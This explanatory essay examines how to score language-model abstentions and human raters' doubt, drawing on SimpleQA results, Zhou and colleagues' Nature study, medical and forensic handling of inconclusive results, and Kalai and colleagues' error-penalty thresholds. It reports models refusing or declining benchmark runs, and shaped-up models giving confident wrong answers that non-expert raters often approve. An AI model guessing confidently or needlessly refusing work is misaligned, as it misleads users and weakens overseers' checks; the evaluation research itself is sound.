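| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22/48 = 46% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24/99 = 24% |

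Out of all questions, o4-mini is two points ahead. Out of attempted questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini is 22 points ahead.

Most of that 22-point lead probably comes from which questions each model chose to answer, rather than from greater knowledge. In the 2026 experiment, which appears to have used the same two models, they were about equally accurate when told to guess. If o4-mini had answered only 48 questions in every 100 and had picked them perfectly, it would have kept all 24 of its correct answers and scored 50%. Picking at random would have left it at about 24%. Picking well is still useful to anyone relying on the answers.

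Attempted-only coding works better for studying the raters. Suppose they approve 40% of the wrong answers from either model. Attempted-only coding correctly gives a false positive rate of 40% for both. Binary coding counts abstentions as errors and gives about 13% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 39% for o4-mini. This gap arises because o4-mini made more errors, but a reader would think people were three times as likely to accept its errors.

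Published "hallucination rates" need the same care because their denominators differ. Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives 26% and 75% for these models. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all replies that are not fully correct, which would give 33% and 99%. Dividing by attempted questions gives 54% and 76%.

Abstaining more often lowers the first two rates even if the model gets no better at choosing when to abstain. At one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis board, at 1%. Such a small model probably knew few of the answers, but it gave wrong answers to only about 1% of the questions it didn't get right.

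### A perfect score on three questions

The main objection to attempted-only accuracy is that a model can score 100% by answering only a few easy questions. A score based on just three answers out of a hundred questions is also weak evidence, since a model that is right only 37% of the time would get all three right about once in twenty attempts. And if a model has made no errors, researchers can't calculate a false positive rate for it in a rater study.

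Something similar happened in a test of AI tools for medical educators. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a 60-item endocrinology exam and asked them to fill in a table of eight facts about each item, such as its type, score, difficulty and chapter, rather than answer it. An item counted as correct only if all eight facts matched the key. Each model did the task three times.

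The researchers calculated "conditional accuracy" from completed output only, and a "task success rate" that counted each failed run as zero. Median conditional accuracy was 99.2%, while the median task success rate was 66.7%.

| Model | Conditional accuracy | Task success | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.7% | Refused the file in one run |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 66.7% | Platform cut off one run |
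| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 33.3% | Declined two runs as beyond its abilities |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.6% | 25.6% | Shortened or reworded one of the fields |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 produced similar amounts of usable work, although one was right every time it attempted an answer and the other was right about a quarter of the time.

The study is good evidence that conditional accuracy can hide a tool's unreliability, but weaker evidence that models inflate their scores by answering mainly easy questions. The models in the first three rows lost whole runs of the same exam, so the runs they completed were no easier than the ones they missed. Some losses were technical failures rather than abstentions, and three runs are too few to estimate how often a model fails. A rater study should probably record timeouts and cut-off replies separately from abstentions, since a timeout doesn't show whether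 the model would have answered.

### What reporting coverage can and cannot repair

The standard reply to the objection is that researchers should always report coverage beside attempted-only accuracy. With 3% printed next to the 100%, few readers would be misled. Coverage also lets them recover the figures that attempted-only coding leaves out. Accuracy out of all questions is coverage times attempted-only accuracy, and

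undetected errors per question = coverage × risk × false positive rate.

In the 200-question example this is 80% × 37.5% × 40%, or 12%, the same as before.

Accuracy on attempted answers is hard to compare between models that answer different shares of the questions, even when each model's coverage is reported. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, but these figures don't show whether it would. They therefore compare models at matched coverage, adjusting one model's confidence threshold until it answers the same share of questions as the other.

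The researchers used this method on TruthRL, which trains a model by giving it +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The trained model had a lower average risk than the original model at the same coverage. It might have become better at answering or better at choosing when to abstain, so the researchers looked at the questions it abstained on and found that the original model had got 84.3% of them wrong. They did the same check with the original model abstaining based on a confidence score. The figure was 59.5% with a simple score and 84.6% with a stronger one, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings differ. Compared with the stronger score, TruthRL's advantage therefore came from better answers. Coverage and attempted-only accuracy could not have shown this, because the check also requires the original model's answers to the withheld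 questions.

An average can also hide which subjects the unanswered questions come from. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its safety filters blocked many questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI, one with an older model answering the blocked questions and one counting refusals as failures. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index with the older model's help and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the model must have refused at least 37.6% of that test. A study whose questions span several subjects should report coverage for each.

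In rater studies, the questions a model attempts also determine which errors the raters see. A model that withholds its least confident answers may remove the mistakes that raters would have spotted most easily. The false positive rate would then rise even though none of the remaining answers had become more persuasive. The same can happen within one model if training changes which questions it attempts. Comparing models that attempt the same share of questions doesn't solve this, because two models can each answer half the questions and still have few in common. Researchers can limit the comparison to questions that both models attempted and got wrong, much as Wen and colleagues did, but this may leave few answers and excludes the questions that only one model attempted.

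## Keeping abstention and rater doubt as separate outcomes

Three-outcome coding gives separate counts of correct replies, wrong replies and abstentions. Readers can calculate binary accuracy, attempted-only accuracy and coverage from these counts, but they can't recover the counts from any one of those figures.

The best reason to keep the counts apart is that people disagree about what an abstention is worth. Suppose training changes a model's replies to 100 questions like this:

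| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| After training | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The model now abstains 45 fewer times, giving 15 more correct answers and 30 more wrong ones. Someone doing a pub quiz would welcome that, because a wrong guess has no penalty, but someone asking about drug doses probably wouldn't. Binary accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, while attempted-only accuracy falls from 60% to 47%, so a study that reported only one of these measures would show either an improvement or a decline.

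Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the same model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, because they ask different things of it and have different requirements. A researcher who merges abstentions with another category decides for every reader how abstentions count toward a model's reliability.

### A three-way count of 4.2 million replies

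*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the largest study built on this coding. It tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, a family built by the open research project BigScience. Some were "raw" models, which had only learned to continue text. Developers had "shaped up" the others by training them further to follow instructions, often with human feedback, or by filtering their outputs.

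The models worked through five sets of tasks.

| Task set | What the model had to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits each | 3,142 |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 |
| Transforms | Edit or reformat information, such as a conference agenda | 730 |

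Zhou and colleagues put every item to the models in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million replies. These were too many to grade by hand, so they wrote pattern-matching rules that coded each reply as correct, avoidant or incorrect. "Avoidant" is broader than abstention as used so far. It includes refusals and admissions of ignorance, but also hedges and text that isn't an answer, which raw models often produce.

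With c, a and i as the numbers of correct, avoidant and incorrect replies, the study uses three main proportions:

- correctness = c / (c + a + i)
- prudence = (c + a) / (c + a + i)
- wrong share of the replies that are not correct = i / (a + i)

Correctness is binary accuracy, and prudence is accuracy with avoidant replies counted as acceptable. In the invented example above, correctness rises from 30% to 45% while prudence falls from 80% to 50%.

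The last measure has the same denominator as the hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues use. Zhou and colleagues call the measure ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. In the example, it rises from 29% (20/70) to 91% (50/55). A model with 98 correct answers, 2 wrong answers and no abstentions scores 100%, although its users would rarely see an error.

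### Fewer avoidant replies and more wrong ones

The models were correct more often as they grew and as developers shaped them up. But the shaped-up models also gave many more wrong answers than the raw ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In the GPT family, avoidance fell steeply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model trained with RLHF, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction but less sharply.

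The models also didn't avoid the questions they were most likely to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues asked people how hard they expected the tasks to be, and used the results to place every item on a difficulty scale. Errors became more common as difficulty rose, but avoidance mostly didn't. A model that couldn't add two 100-digit numbers would usually give a wrong total instead of declining. The researchers suggest that developers encouraged this by penalising answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

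Much of the avoidance that disappeared after shaping was irrelevant text, such as a raw model's off-topic reply to a sum, rather than caution. Zhou and colleagues found that the avoidant replies that remained had shifted somewhat from irrelevant text to admissions of ignorance. They welcome this shift, but it was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance. Users still lose out from that fall, because a plausible wrong total is harder to spot than irrelevant text.

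The study is also only indirect evidence about preference training. In each of the six matched BLOOM pairs, one model had been further trained on many tasks with instructions, but without human preferences. The three LLaMA-2 pairs are more relevant because their chat versions had gone through RLHF. Those versions had also received other instruction and safety training, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of preferences.

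All of these models are now at least three years old. As the SimpleQA results showed, recent models range from declining most questions to declining almost none. The finding may therefore be out of date, but the three-way count is still useful because it would show a change in either direction.

### Nine cells in place of four

Zhou and colleagues also ran a study with human raters, mostly non-experts recruited through the online platform Prolific. The raters marked each model output as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure.

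If we leave out "unsure" for now, three kinds of reply and three verdicts make nine cells. The table below fills them in for the earlier example, in which the model answered 100 of 200 questions correctly, answered 60 wrongly and abstained on 40. The raters approve the same replies as before, but they now also mark each of the others as a wrong answer or no answer.

| Ground truth | Verdict: correct | Verdict: avoidant | Verdict: incorrect | Total |
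|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80, answer accepted | 4, answer taken for a non-answer | 16, answer rejected | 100 |
| Avoidant | 0, non-answer taken for a correct answer | 36, non-answer recognised | 4, non-answer taken for an error | 40 |
| Incorrect | 24, error undetected | 6, error taken for a non-answer | 30, error caught | 60 |

In the two-by-two table, "false positive" could mean only one thing, because there was one positive verdict and one kind of reply that didn't deserve it. Zhou and colleagues warn that terms such as false positive and false negative don't carry over easily to nine cells. A researcher who wants a false positive rate from this table has at least four to choose from, starting with the binary and attempted-only rates from before:

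| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals among all replies that are not correct | 24/100 | 24% |
| Approvals among wrong answers | 24/60 | 40% |
| The same, without the errors that raters took for non-answers | 24/54 | 44% |
| Wrong answers that raters took to be correct or avoidant | 30/60 | 50% |

The 40% figure is the most useful for a study of persuasion. The six wrong answers that raters took for non-answers probably misled nobody about the facts, so they belong among the errors that failed to convince. The 50% figure suits a study of whether people can recognise a false claim. If a paper reports only a "false positive rate", readers can't tell which of these rates it is.

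Zhou and colleagues treat the bottom-left cell, where a rater takes an incorrect answer to be correct, as the dangerous one. They plotted this error against difficulty and looked for a safe region, a range of difficulty in which the model rarely erred and people noticed when it did. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Both are simple to check. For example, anyone can compare the letters of a word with those of its anagram. Raters knew that some questions were harder, but they didn't reject answers to those questions more often, even though more of those answers were wrong.

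The article breaks these errors down by difficulty, not by model. It is therefore good evidence that non-experts overlook many wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether shaping made a given wrong answer harder to spot.

### When the rater cannot tell

Adding "unsure" as a possible verdict gives the table a fourth column and twelve cells in total. Most rater studies report fewer than twelve categories, so the researcher has to decide how to count the unsure verdicts, and this decision can matter as much as the treatment of abstentions.

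If raters approve 40 of 100 wrong answers, reject 45 and are unsure about 15, the false positive rate depends on how the researcher counts the unsure verdicts. The rate is 40% (40/100) if they count as rejections, 47.1% (40/85) if they are dropped, and 55% (55/100) if they count as approvals. Wen and colleagues treated a rating of 50% confidence as non-approval, which is the rule that gives the lowest of these figures.

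The choice can reverse a result. Suppose the model's arguments are clearer after training, and raters reach a verdict on every answer. They now approve 44 of the 100 wrong answers and reject 56.

| How the researcher counts "unsure" | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As rejection | 40% | 44% | up 4 points |
| Dropped | 47.1% | 44% | down 3.1 points |
| As approval | 55% | 44% | down 11 points |

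Four more raters in every hundred now believe a wrong answer, and eleven more reject one. Whether raters have become easier to mislead depends on what they would have done when they were unsure.

The way a study counts doubt about correct answers also affects its false negative rate. Suppose raters approve 70 of 100 correct answers, reject 10 and are unsure about 20. The false negative rate is 30% if "unsure" counts as rejection, 12.5% if unsure verdicts are dropped and 10% if "unsure" counts as approval. Counting "unsure" as rejection gives the lowest false positive rate but the highest false negative rate, so a paper that reports only one of these rates shows half of the effect.

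Medicine and forensic science have argued for years about how to count inconclusive results, which correspond to a rater's doubt rather than a model's abstention. The scan or forensic examiner is like the rater, and the patient or pair of bullets is like the answer. A patient with an unclear scan still either has the disease or doesn't, just as an answer the rater can't judge is still either right or wrong. When a model abstains, it gives no answer for the rater to be unsure about.

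### Inconclusive tests in medicine

Studies of diagnostic tests traditionally use a two-by-two table of positive and negative results against the presence or absence of disease. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend a three-by-two table, with a third row for inconclusive results. They note that, according to 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies, only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether they had any such results.

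Researchers often lump together two kinds of inconclusive test result. An invalid result comes from a test that failed, as when skin bacteria contaminate a urine sample, and repeating the test may give a clear answer. A valid inconclusive result comes from a test that worked but gave no clear answer, and a repeat would probably give the same result. Rater studies have both kinds. If a rater's browser crashes, researchers can reasonably drop the verdict and report the loss. If the rater reads the whole answer and can't tell whether it is right, the doubt is a valid inconclusive result.

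Shinkins and colleagues illustrate the choices with a study of CT scans for bladder cancer.

| Scan result | Cancer present | Cancer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Valid inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

When the 111 inconclusive results are left out, 130 of the 131 patients with a positive scan, or 99%, had cancer. But after an unclear scan, doctors would examine the bladder with a camera, as they would after a positive one. Shinkins and colleagues therefore group the inconclusive results with the positive ones, and the share of patients in the combined group who had cancer falls to 140 out of 242, or 58%.

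They advise analysing a test according to how people will use it, and they say that no single treatment of inconclusive results is best everywhere. The same reasoning applies to raters, but the terms are reversed. A rater who approves a wrong answer resembles a scan that misses a cancer, which doctors call a false negative and rater studies call a false positive. If people who are unsure about an answer check it, their doubt protects them much as an unclear scan does when it leads to a camera examination, so it makes sense to count doubt as rejection. If they are in a hurry and use the answer anyway, doubt has the same consequences as approval. Most rater studies could find out which is more common with one extra question.

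A stricter rule, "intention to diagnose", counts every inconclusive result against the test. An unclear scan counts as a missed case if the patient is sick and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of methods, recommends this rule to avoid overstating accuracy. For the bladder scans, the share of cancers detected is 94% when inconclusive results are left out, and would fall to 88% (130/148) under this rule. For the raters in the example, the rule would give a false positive rate of 55% and a false negative rate of 30%, the higher figure in each case.

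*Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013), a dissertation based on a 2012 article in the *BMJ*, measured how much this matters for CT scans of the coronary arteries. Only 26 of 120 eligible studies reported enough detail to build both kinds of table. Pooled sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the scan detects, was 98.2% with unreadable scans left out and 92.7% under intention to diagnose. Schütz concludes that the lower figure more realistically reflects how the test performs in practice.

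Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, disagree and treat an unreadable scan as missing data. If the chance that a scan is unreadable depends only on whether the patient is ill, and not on what the scan would otherwise have shown, then the readable scans are a fair sample, and dropping the rest biases neither sensitivity nor specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the scan clears). In simulations that met this condition, intention to diagnose understated both by about 12% of their true values when a tenth of the scans were unreadable. Ma and colleagues then reanalysed the same 26 studies with each rule.

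| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Always counted against the test | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| Ma and colleagues' missing-data model | 98.0% | 87.5% |

Ma and colleagues estimate how accurate the scan is when it works, while Schütz estimates how often it gives a doctor the right answer. Ma and colleagues' condition is easier to believe for a technical failure than for a rater's doubt. Raters are unsure because of something in the answer, such as an argument they can't follow, and this would probably also affect their verdict if they had to give one. Dropping doubtful verdicts then leaves a sample of the answers that were easier to judge.

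Medical researchers still have to choose whether to include unreadable results when they calculate a test's accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) examined 285 coronary vessels in candidates for heart valve replacement, and 78 of the vessels were unreadable. The scan's overall accuracy was 87% when those vessels were excluded and 66% when they were included.

### Inconclusive verdicts in forensic science

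Forensic examiners compare two fingerprints, bullets or handwriting samples and decide whether they have the same source. They can report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Researchers test them with "black box" studies, which closely resemble rater studies. The researchers know whether the items in each pair have the same source, and they don't ask the examiners to explain their reasoning. A false positive is an identification of two items from different sources.

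American courts consider error rates when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) explains that calculating a rate would be straightforward if examiners had to choose between a match and a non-match. However, they very often say "inconclusive". *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) recalculates the false positive rates of two large studies under different rules.

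| Treatment of inconclusive verdicts | Fingerprints | Bullets, examiners who made exclusions | Bullets, examiners who made none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Dropped | 0.2% | 1.8% | 100% |
| Counted as errors | 21% | 58% | 100% |

The bullet examiners in the last column never excluded a match based on fine individual marks. Some may have been following laboratory policy. The FBI, for example, forbids such exclusions unless the examiner has access to a gun of the same make and model. Their only firm verdicts on bullets from different guns were therefore mistaken identifications, so dropping the inconclusive verdicts leaves only errors. Luby and Kadane also give a half-credit version, which counts each inconclusive verdict as half an error and yields an error rate of 29.8% for the examiners who did make exclusions.

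Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an examiner who reports "inconclusive" makes an error if the pair of bullets carries enough information for a competent examiner to reach a conclusion. They would use a panel of experts, or the consensus of the examiners in the study, to decide which pairs really are inconclusive. In earlier work, Dror and Langenburg warned that the category lets examiners avoid deciding hard cases. If it never counts against them, they can keep their error rate low by using it whenever a mistake seems possible.

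Arkes and Koehler reply that an inconclusive verdict describes the evidence, not the source of the bullets. Two bullets either came from the same gun or didn't, and "I can't tell" contradicts neither possibility, so Arkes and Koehler oppose scoring it as correct or incorrect. Others object to the expert panel because agreement among experts shows that they judge alike, not that they are right.

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, compared several rules, including one that counts inconclusive verdicts as exclusions, equivalent to counting a rater's "unsure" as rejection. They also found that in some regions examiners gave inconclusive verdicts notably more often for items from different sources than for items from the same source. Luby and Kadane's counts for the bullet study show the same pattern, with examiners reaching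 no conclusion on 66% of the different-source pairs and 22% of the same-source pairs. With equal numbers of both, three quarters of the inconclusive verdicts would concern bullets from different guns. In the fingerprint study the pattern was reversed, with 29% for different sources and 63% for the same source.

Doubt can thus be evidence about the truth, but which answer it supports depends on the study. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary methods.

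| Method and true state | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Methods 3 and 4 both have a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 1%, but these error rates alone don't determine what an inconclusive result means. If the sources were equally likely beforehand to be the same or different, an inconclusive result would mean an 80% chance that they differ with Method 3 and a 20% chance with Method 4.

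Swofford and colleagues also describe a method that returns "inconclusive" for every pair. Its error rates are 0%, because it makes no false identifications or false exclusions, but it is useless. They recommend publishing the full table of verdicts against the truth. They treat an inconclusive verdict as neither correct nor incorrect, but as appropriate or inappropriate depending on whether the examiner followed the method's rules. By that standard, a programming rater who says "unsure" without running the program, when the instructions required it, has given an inappropriate verdict but not an incorrect one.

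Recording doubt in its own column seems the best way to settle most of the dispute for rater studies, because one table can then serve two kinds of study. Arkes and Koehler are right that a doubtful rater hasn't been misled, so a study of how often people believe wrong answers should not count doubt as approval. But the rater hasn't detected the error either, as Dror and Scurich point out, so doubt should not count as success in a study of how well people can supervise a model.

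The two sides of a dispute may differ little once the counts are public, as in a disagreement over error rates in forensic handwriting comparison. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected to a false positive rate of 3.1% (114 errors in 3,713 decisions) because the denominator included inconclusive verdicts. Excluding them raised the rate to 3.6% (114 in 3,166). Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted inconclusive verdicts as neither errors nor correct decisions, and that they had already reported Kukucka's preferred figure among several others.

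### Whether doubt comes from the rater or the answer

Luby and Kadane argue that researchers need not treat all inconclusive verdicts alike. They imagine eight examiners judging the same four items, with a quarter of all verdicts inconclusive. In one case, two examiners say "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do. In another, all eight say it about one item and no other. Researchers can reasonably attribute the doubt to the two examiners in the first case and to the difficult item in the second.

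For real data, which fall between these extremes, they measure how much the rate of inconclusive verdicts varies between examiners and how much it varies between items. The share that they attribute to examiners is

examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

They treat that share of the inconclusive verdicts as potential errors and attribute the rest to the people who chose the items. They also fit a statistical model that estimates each examiner's tendency to say "inconclusive" and each item's tendency to provoke it, because examiners often see different items. *‘Inconclusives’* (Biedermann, 2026), a commentary on their paper, describes an examiner's share of inconclusive verdicts as a measure of assertiveness.

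A rater study could use this method if several raters judged each answer. With only one verdict per answer, it is impossible to tell whether the rater was timid or the answer was confusing. The comparison before and after training would be especially useful, because if the same raters become unsure about many more answers, the answers themselves have probably changed.

Doubt that all the raters share can still be a problem, though. Eight raters who know no chemistry might all be unsure about an answer that any chemist could immediately reject. The formula would attribute their doubt to the answer, although the choice of raters caused it.

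### The cost of a larger table

A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs an overall comparison, which nine or twelve separate cells don't provide. The categories may also point in opposite directions, as correctness and prudence did for Zhou and colleagues. They propose six indicators, which are harder to rank models by than one: correctness, prudence, two measures of how stable a model's results are when a question is reworded, and two of how closely its failures follow human expectations of difficulty.

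Researchers can name one main rate before they collect the data and publish the full counts beside it, so that readers who prefer another rate can calculate it. Readers can merge categories themselves, but they can't recover separate counts from a merged total. Naming the rate in advance also stops researchers from picking whichever of a dozen cells changed most. They still need to choose the main rate carefully, because Shinkins and colleagues warn that readers tend to interpret only the familiar statistics and that reviews pooling many studies usually leave the others out.

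Small samples are a more serious problem. In the nine-cell example, raters took 6 of the 60 wrong answers (10%) for non-answers, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 20%. Even if the number doubled to 12 after training, the change could easily be chance. Researchers with a few hundred verdicts should not draw conclusions from cells of this size.

The extra categories don't affect the dangerous cell, wrong answers that raters approved, because they divide only the verdicts that were not approvals. Raters approved 24 of the 60 wrong answers, and the estimate of 40% is equally precise whether the other 36 verdicts are in one cell or three. A study that is too small for the larger table can therefore still report the same false positive rate and print the remaining counts for anyone who wants to pool them with another study.

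When raters are unsure, researchers can also report a range of error rates. Luby and Kadane cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance on medical tests that in effect calculates the lower bound by counting all inconclusive results as correct and the upper bound by counting them all as errors. For the untrained model's 100 wrong answers, with 15 unsure verdicts, the range is 40% to 55%. If raters approved 60 of the trained model's wrong answers and were unsure about 10, its range would be 60% to 70%, and its errors would have won more approval however the unsure verdicts were counted. The 44% in the earlier example falls inside the untrained model's range, so that result depends on how they are counted. A range is helpful only when doubt is fairly rare. For the bullet examiners who made exclusions, it would run from 0.8% to 58%.

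## Scoring abstentions by a stated cost of error

The value of an abstention depends on how bad an error would be, so Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state a numerical penalty for errors in the question. Evaluators can then score an abstention relative to right and wrong answers without deciding whether it is a success or a failure.

Examiners have long set a stated penalty for wrong answers when testing people. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams take marks off for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Candidates learn the penalty from the instructions, so they can work out when a guess is worth making.

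### When answering pays

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence is above t and abstain otherwise.

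| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

(The preprint misprints the cost at 0.75 as 2.) A threshold of 0 gives binary coding, with no cost for errors.

The 2026 version in *Nature* awards 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the scores in the preprint. The same conversion applies to every reply, so at any threshold t the two versions rank models, or policies for when to answer, in the same order. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several thresholds, because the preprint's scale gives much more weight to the high ones.

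The rule extends to any set of payoffs in which a correct answer earns the most and a wrong one the least. Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds

(abstention − wrong) / (correct − wrong).

For example, Kalai and colleagues mention that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With 0 for an abstention, the threshold is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 50%.

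### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues also prove that abstaining is never the best response when a binary grader gives it no credit. They assume that a question has a finite number of possible replies and that at least one reply other than an abstention would earn the point. The probabilities that the model assigns to each reply being correct must therefore add up to at least 1. At least one reply then has a probability above zero, and so a higher expected score than an abstention, which always scores zero.

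A model with no information about a stranger's birthday can still name a date, with a chance of about 1 in 365 of being right. The preprint gives the example of its first author, Adam Kalai. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for his birthday in three attempts, although it was instructed to answer only if it knew the date. With a penalty of one hundredth of a point for a wrong answer, such a guess would lower the expected score, because the confidence threshold for answering would be about 1%.

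The proof covers models that can search the web, since a search may find nothing. But it describes the strategy that scores the most points, which models don't necessarily follow. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy. The worry is that developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, and so gradually favour the versions that guess.

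### The 200-question example with a price on errors

The untrained model in the earlier example gave 100 correct answers and 60 wrong ones and abstained 40 times. Suppose that after preference training it gives 100 correct answers and 95 wrong ones and abstains 5 times. Its score per question is the number of correct answers minus the cost of an error times the number of wrong answers, all divided by 200.

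| Threshold t | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | −0.40 | −0.925 |

Binary accuracy does not change, because the 35 new answers are all wrong and the abstentions they replaced also scored zero. Any penalty for wrong answers makes the trained model score worse. At a threshold of 0.75, both scores are negative, so a model that abstained on every question would score higher.

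The score also combines the two figures that attempted-only coding reports separately:

score = coverage × (attempted-only accuracy − t) / (1 − t).

Before training, the model attempted 80% of the questions and got 62.5% of those right, which gives a score of −0.40 at a threshold of 0.75. A model that correctly answers three easy questions out of a hundred and skips the rest scores only 0.03, so it can't rank first by avoiding questions.

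Training usually turns some abstentions into correct answers and others into wrong ones. The score then rises only if the threshold is below

extra correct answers / (extra correct answers + extra wrong answers).

In the 100-question example, training produced 15 more correct answers and 30 more wrong ones, so this break-even threshold is 15/45, or 33%. The trained model is better for anyone who would act on an answer with a lower chance of being right, and worse for anyone who would need a higher chance.

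The same calculation largely settles the comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. In the 2026 results, o4-mini's share of correct answers was 4.6 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 56 points higher, so the break-even threshold is 4.6/60.6, or about 8%. Binary accuracy put o4-mini ahead, but GPT-5-mini scores higher at any threshold above that, and few people would want answers with only an 8% chance of being correct.

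### Four frontier models under stated thresholds

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rule changes which version of a model looks better. In February 2026 they put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models, with and without a method for reducing errors. With the method, the model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

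Each cell below gives the score without this consistency check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at t = 0.5, no rule stated | Score at t = 0.5, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
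| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When the prompt stated no rule, the check removed many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The score at t = 0.5 subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so accuracy minus that score, for the same replies, is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5 that share fell from 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

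When the rule was stated, the check improved the scores of all four models at every threshold tested. The small gains in the "told to guess" column come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless there, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

Stating the rule also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. As the threshold went up, the models abstained more in all cases but one. They still didn't abstain enough, and without the check all four models had negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

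### A reward for abstaining and a penalty for errors

Models may respond quite differently to rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors, even though in theory an evaluator can use either equally well to raise the threshold for answering. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini the payoffs, which they varied, and asked it factual questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

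The threshold in this table follows from the formula for general payoffs, and readers can calculate the share answered from the paper's other figures.

| Correct, wrong, abstain | Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
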